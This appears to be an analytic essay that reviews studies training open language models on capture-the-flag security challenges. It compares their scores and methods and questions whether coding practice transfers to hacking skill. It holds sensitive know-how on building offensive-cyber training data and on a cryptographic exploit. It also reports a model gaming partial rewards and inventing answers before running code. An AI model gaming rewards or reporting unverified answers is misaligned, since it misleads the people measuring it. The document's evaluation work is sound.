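The Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo scores cover the same 323 challenges and measure success on a single attempt. The challenges are 91 at high-school level, 192 from a university competition and the 40 professional tasks of Cybench. Qwen3-32B solved 71 of the 323 before training, 108 after the Cyber-Zero training and 103 after the CTF-Dojo training. Muzsai and colleagues used much easier puzzles and counted a success in any of eight attempts, so their percentages are not comparable with these scores.

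Both Zhuo studies trained by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded attempts that succeeded.

### How a write-up becomes a training example

CTF organisers often shut down their servers after a competition, which makes it hard to record new attempts, but the players' write-ups stay online. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues turned these into practice sessions by having one language model play the solver and another play the computer.

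The researchers collected write-ups from CTFtime, the ranking website, and discarded any that were shorter than 1,000 characters or lacked a flag they could check. They also removed write-ups from every competition that supplied challenges for their tests. This left 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges.

Two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general open model, then simulated each challenge, one as the solver and the other as the terminal. The solver received the task description and the files, but not the solution. The terminal received the write-up and the flag, and generated plausible output for each command. If the solver got stuck, the terminal could add a short hint, and without these hints the solver struggled to find flags. The solver's prompt included instructions to make mistakes on purpose and a warning that it would lose the competition if it finished in fewer than ten steps.

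One published example is a cryptography challenge called yadlp, which combines pairs of numbers by an unusual rule. The solver treated each pair (x, y) as a single number x + y·a, where a is a new symbol with a fixed square. The rule then becomes ordinary multiplication, and standard mathematical software can recover the secret exponents that encode the flag.

This example also shows the danger of inventing the computer's output. The summary of the attempt gives the square as a² = D, where D is a constant in the challenge, and reports that the solver confirmed this by testing it. But the challenge code multiplies pairs as

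(x₁, y₁) · (x₂, y₂) = (x₁x₂ + D·y₁y₂, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + 2y₁y₂)

which requires a² = D + 2a. Either the summary is careless, or the simulated terminal confirmed a step that a real computer would have rejected.

Zhuo and colleagues kept an attempt only if it ended with the correct flag, used one command per turn and followed the harness's format. They used another language-model check to compare each attempt with its write-up. They also dropped attempts longer than 32,768 tokens because of limited computing power. With three attempts per write-up, they started with at most 18,564 attempts and kept 9,464. They then fine-tuned each model on two passes through this set.

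### Practice at getting unstuck

The training made models much less likely to repeat commands. Among attempts that finished within the context window and turn limit, the share in which Qwen3-8B issued the same command three times in a row fell from 46% to 19%. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 17% to 7%.

The most revealing ablation changed how the practice attempts were made. Instead of having two models take turns, Zhuo and colleagues generated the whole session in one go. These sessions were shorter and tidier, with few commands that failed. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B on the high-school challenges:

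| Training | Attempts stuck in a loop | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Sessions generated in one go | 73.5% | 25.3% |
| Sessions acted out turn by turn | 11.1% | 64.8% |

Training on the tidy sessions made the model worse. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, falling from 60.4% to 34.1% with tidy sessions and rising to 73.6% with the messier ones. Training on correct solutions was evidently not enough. A model trained on few examples of failed commands may not learn how to recover from one, so it repeats the same command. The two sets of sessions may also have differed in size or quality, but the effect is large and appears in both models.

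*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the imitation stage, it compared 2,000 recordings of attempts guided by a known solution with 2,000 recordings of unguided attempts. The unguided recordings, which included exploration and recovery from errors, appeared to help more.

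This gives some support to a modified coding explanation. Models also practise recovering from failed commands when they debug software, so coding practice could help with CTFs even if it taught nothing about security. But in both studies the model learned to recover while working on security tasks, and neither study shows that recovery skills learned from debugging software would carry over to CTFs.

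The CTF-Dojo experiment suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. Zhuo and colleagues built 658 working challenges from a public archive and had DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, attempt them. They kept up to two successful attempts per challenge, which gave them 486 training examples from 274 challenges. Most of these examples were only 5 to 15 turns long. Training on them raised Qwen3-32B's score by 9.9 points. Training on almost 20 times as many simulated examples raised it by 11.4. It is hard to teach much cryptography or reverse engineering in 486 short examples, so the training probably helped the model use what it had learned earlier.

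### A software-repair model attempts CTFs

If coding training drove the gains, a model trained only on software tasks should improve at CTFs. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with SWE-agent-LM, an open model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder for software engineering. They compared it with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, then gave both models the Cyber-Zero training. The counts below are for the 32-billion-parameter models and are converted from the published percentages.

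| Model | High school (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | Total (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| SWE-agent-LM | 31 | 8 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 after CTF training | 65 | 19 | 6 | 90 |
| SWE-agent-LM after CTF training | 65 | 13 | 7 | 85 |

SWE-agent-LM solved 34 fewer challenges than Qwen2.5, a gap too large to be due to chance. EnIGMA+, the test harness, includes the file-editing and search tools of SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, so it should not have been especially unfamiliar to SWE-agent-LM.

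The Cyber-Zero study calls the comparison model Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model, but the CTF-Dojo study reports identical scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the model from which SWE-agent-LM was made. The Coder label is probably correct, because the Cyber-Zero study also cites the Coder model's technical report. If so, the comparison shows the same model before and after software training. Otherwise, the gap could partly reflect differences between the two Qwen2.5 models.

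Zhuo and colleagues go further than their results allow when they conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to cybersecurity. Of the 34 lost challenges, 31 were at high-school level, where a capable model should mostly succeed if it follows instructions and uses its tools properly. Both models solved very few of the harder challenges. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM solved no challenges at all, and the researchers read its attempts and found that it failed to follow basic instructions. They suspected that it had overfitted, meaning that it had become so specialised in software repair that it could no longer handle other tasks.

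The scores after CTF training support that diagnosis. The 7-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM went from solving no challenges to solving about 54, level with the Qwen2.5 model of its size. The larger version solved only five fewer than its Qwen2.5 counterpart. The software training had therefore not destroyed the ability to solve CTFs, but it gave no advantage either. If the models had learned useful habits from software repair, they should have finished ahead once CTF training had fixed their problems with instructions.

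A newer comparison shows that further training can raise or lower a model's score. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and two models made from it by different kinds of further training. On the university challenges, the original model scored 19.68%, Nex-N2-mini scored 4.79% and Ornith 1.5 scored 23.40%. These percentages are consistent with 37, 9 and 44 solves out of 188 challenges. The loss of 28 solves is too large to be due to chance, though the gain of seven could be.

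*Feyospace-v1* concludes that coding-oriented training "does not reliably transfer" to CTFs, and that the effect depends on whether the training examples teach the security reasoning the challenges require. The first conclusion fits the scores well, but the second is harder to establish from two finished models, because they may also differ in how much their training damaged their ability to follow instructions, as with SWE-agent-LM.

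*CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of known flaws that Anthropic used to test Claude, found that models fine-tuned for software engineering also performed poorly on it. The paper suggests this is because repairing a bug often requires a small change in one place, while triggering a security flaw can require understanding how input travels through a whole codebase. This would limit what a model can learn from bug fixes, though OpenAI's broader coding tasks, such as large rewrites and code review, should provide more relevant practice.

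The reverse test would be to train a model on CTFs and then measure how well it repairs software. An improvement would suggest that the two kinds of work share a general skill. Zhuo and colleagues tested their trained models only on CTFs, so their studies don't show whether CTF training improves software repair.

### Reinforcement learning on ciphers

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own attempts, which is closer to how frontier developers train their models. Their program could generate puzzles from 50 types of cryptographic weakness, changing the keys and the flag each time. The model could write and run Python up to four times per attempt. Training took about 250 steps. In each step, the model tried four puzzles eight times each, and GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, compared the attempts.

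An attempt earned 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for running code without an error, 0.2 for a properly formatted tool request and 0.1 for a properly formatted answer. A wrong answer could therefore earn up to 0.8. The model solved hard puzzles so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead, so Muzsai and colleagues trained it only on easy puzzles.

The model learned to use its tools before it learned to solve many puzzles. At first, it often wrote a working script but invented an answer in the same message, before the script could run. The share of attempts that ran code without an error rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. Correctly formatted answers rose from 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose gradually throughout, from 10% to 30%. The later gains suggest that the model learned more than formatting, but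 they could have come from better scripts, better ideas or both.

The scores that Muzsai and colleagues report exaggerate the improvement from training, partly because the tests before and after were different. In the paper's tables, the score before training is 10%, measured on 50 easy, medium and hard puzzles, while the scores after training are 88% to 90%, measured only on easy ones. The introduction gives the starting score as 35%, which is probably the figure for the easy puzzles alone. The scores before and after training also allow eight attempts at each puzzle. When the researchers required at least five of the eight to succeed, the trained models passed only 14% to 24% of the easy puzzles.

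The gains carried over to other tests unevenly. On 120 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for students, training with hints raised the score by 11 points, while training without hints raised it by one. Most of those challenges included files that the agent could not process well, which limited both gains.

On a set of multiple-choice questions about cryptography, the best version's score with eight attempts per question rose from 4% to 19%. If each question has one correct answer, random guessing among eight options would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 66% of the time. Both scores are far below that, so the model must have been failing mainly for a reason other than not knowing cryptography, such as the format of its answers. The gain is therefore weak evidence that it understood cryptography better.

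### Reasoning and tools together

Before training Llama, Muzsai and colleagues ran several existing models on their 50 test puzzles, with and without Python. They gave no hints in these runs and allowed eight attempts:

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 34% |
| o3 | 32% | 92% |

Without Python, the reasoning model o3 was barely ahead of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning. With Python, o3 solved 29 more puzzles than GPT-4.1. Its lead was 52 points larger with Python than without it (92 − 34 − 32 + 26 = 52). This interaction is a much stronger sign that reasoning and tool use reinforce each other than anything in the comparisons of OpenAI's own releases.

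But the table compares access to tools, not training in their use. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools, so its advantage with Python may come from that training as well as from reasoning. The researchers also allowed 4,096 tokens without Python and 8,192 with it. The lower limit cut off some of o3's long reasoning, so its score without Python is probably too low and the estimated interaction too high.

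The Cyber-Zero results offer another rough test of reasoning training. Qwen3 came after Qwen2.5, and according to *Antares* (2026), a study of models that locate security flaws, its developers used imitation followed by GRPO, then had strong models teach weaker ones. Zhuo and colleagues gave both generations the same CTF practice:

| Size | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
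|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 14.9% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 33.4% |

Before CTF training, Qwen3 outperformed the older generation at the two smaller sizes but not at the largest, so any gains in reasoning did not automatically make it much better at hacking. After CTF training, it outperformed the older generation at every size.

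This looks like the interaction in the invented four-version example. At the largest size, the interaction is 6.7 points, but the margin of error is about 10 points if the four scores come from separate samples. At 14 billion parameters, the older generation gained slightly more from the practice. The generations also differ in their pre-training data, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of Qwen3's lead.

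None of these studies trained a model on mathematics alone and then tested it on CTFs. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Pan and colleagues, described earlier, who found that programming practice made one version of a small model better at mathematics and another version worse. Both subjects involve single answers rather than long terminal sessions, so for CTFs the result is only a warning that transfer depends on the starting model.

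### Larger open models in the same harness

For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues also tested several larger models without further training, again with 40 turns in EnIGMA+:

| Model | High school | University | Professional | All 323 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 72.5% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 25.1% |
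| Qwen3-Coder | 70.3% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 24.5% |

DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model, beat Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder at every level. Qwen3-Coder is a programming model, and *Antares* lists Kimi K2 among the large models whose developers used reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. If agentic coding training were the main source of CTF skill, both should have beaten DeepSeek-V3-0324.

The lead is only five or six points, and scores in this harness can vary by almost that much. The Cyber-Zero study reports 43.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmarks, rather than 39.0%. The three open models were also built on different base models, so their ranking could reflect pre-training. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, would remove that problem.

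The lead almost disappeared when the models had more help. While collecting training examples for CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder six attempts at each challenge, varied details such as file paths and port numbers between attempts, and supplied write-ups where they could. DeepSeek solved 230 of the 658 challenges and Qwen3-Coder solved 225. Qwen3-Coder, the programming model, solved slightly more cryptography challenges (115 to 110) and slightly fewer web challenges (6 to 8). Their specialities would suggest the opposite, though the differences are tiny.

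Zhuo and colleagues added write-ups, with the flags removed, to the prompts for the 150 or so challenges that had them. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score across all 658 challenges from 36.2% to 46.4% and Qwen3-14B's from 12.9% to 21.1%. The models had the same tools as before, so many of their failures came from not knowing what to try. Better reasoning or more security knowledge could supply the missing idea. Write-ups also often include commands and code, so some of the improvement may come from easier execution.

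### How far the results apply to frontier models

These experiments are better evidence of how training can affect CTF scores than of how much it affected OpenAI's models. Much of the gain came from correcting failures that frontier models mostly no longer have, such as repeating a command or inventing an answer before running the code. After training, Qwen3-32B still solved only 7 of Cybench's 40 professional tasks, while OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on challenges at that level.

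Of these results, the poor ones for software training may be the least applicable to models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SWE-agent-LM's narrow fine-tuning apparently damaged its ability to follow other instructions. The reasoning model beneath GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was trained in several fields, which makes overfitting to one of them less likely. Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, also trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and rewards it more when it recovers from them. That kind of practice helped most in the Cyber-Zero ablation.

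Muzsai and colleagues also trained at a much smaller scale than some developers, using an 8-billion-parameter model, a single graphics processor and about 8,000 attempts. *Antares* notes that developers have applied agentic reinforcement learning to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A larger model solves hard tasks more often at the start, so it can learn from tasks that gave Llama almost no useful reward. Size may also help with imitation, since the CTF-Dojo training added 5.6 points for the two smaller Qwen3 models and 9.9 for the largest.

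The small experiments also could not test OpenAI's main explanation for Codex-Max's performance, that it can sustain work across several context windows. Zhuo and colleagues stopped every test attempt after 40 turns and trained only on sessions that fit within 32,768 tokens. If coding practice helps mainly by teaching a model to keep working for hundreds of turns, their tests would have missed most of the benefit.

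Security training may also help a model make fewer, better-targeted attempts. *Feyospace-v1* tested this on 1,507 tasks in which a model submits inputs meant to trigger a software flaw. The base model submitted candidates repeatedly and used the feedback to guide its search. After further training, it needed fewer submissions because it refined each input before trying it. By contrast, OpenAI described vulnerability discovery by Codex-Max as almost a matter of brute force, which is some evidence that the 2025 gains did not depend on the same kind of training.
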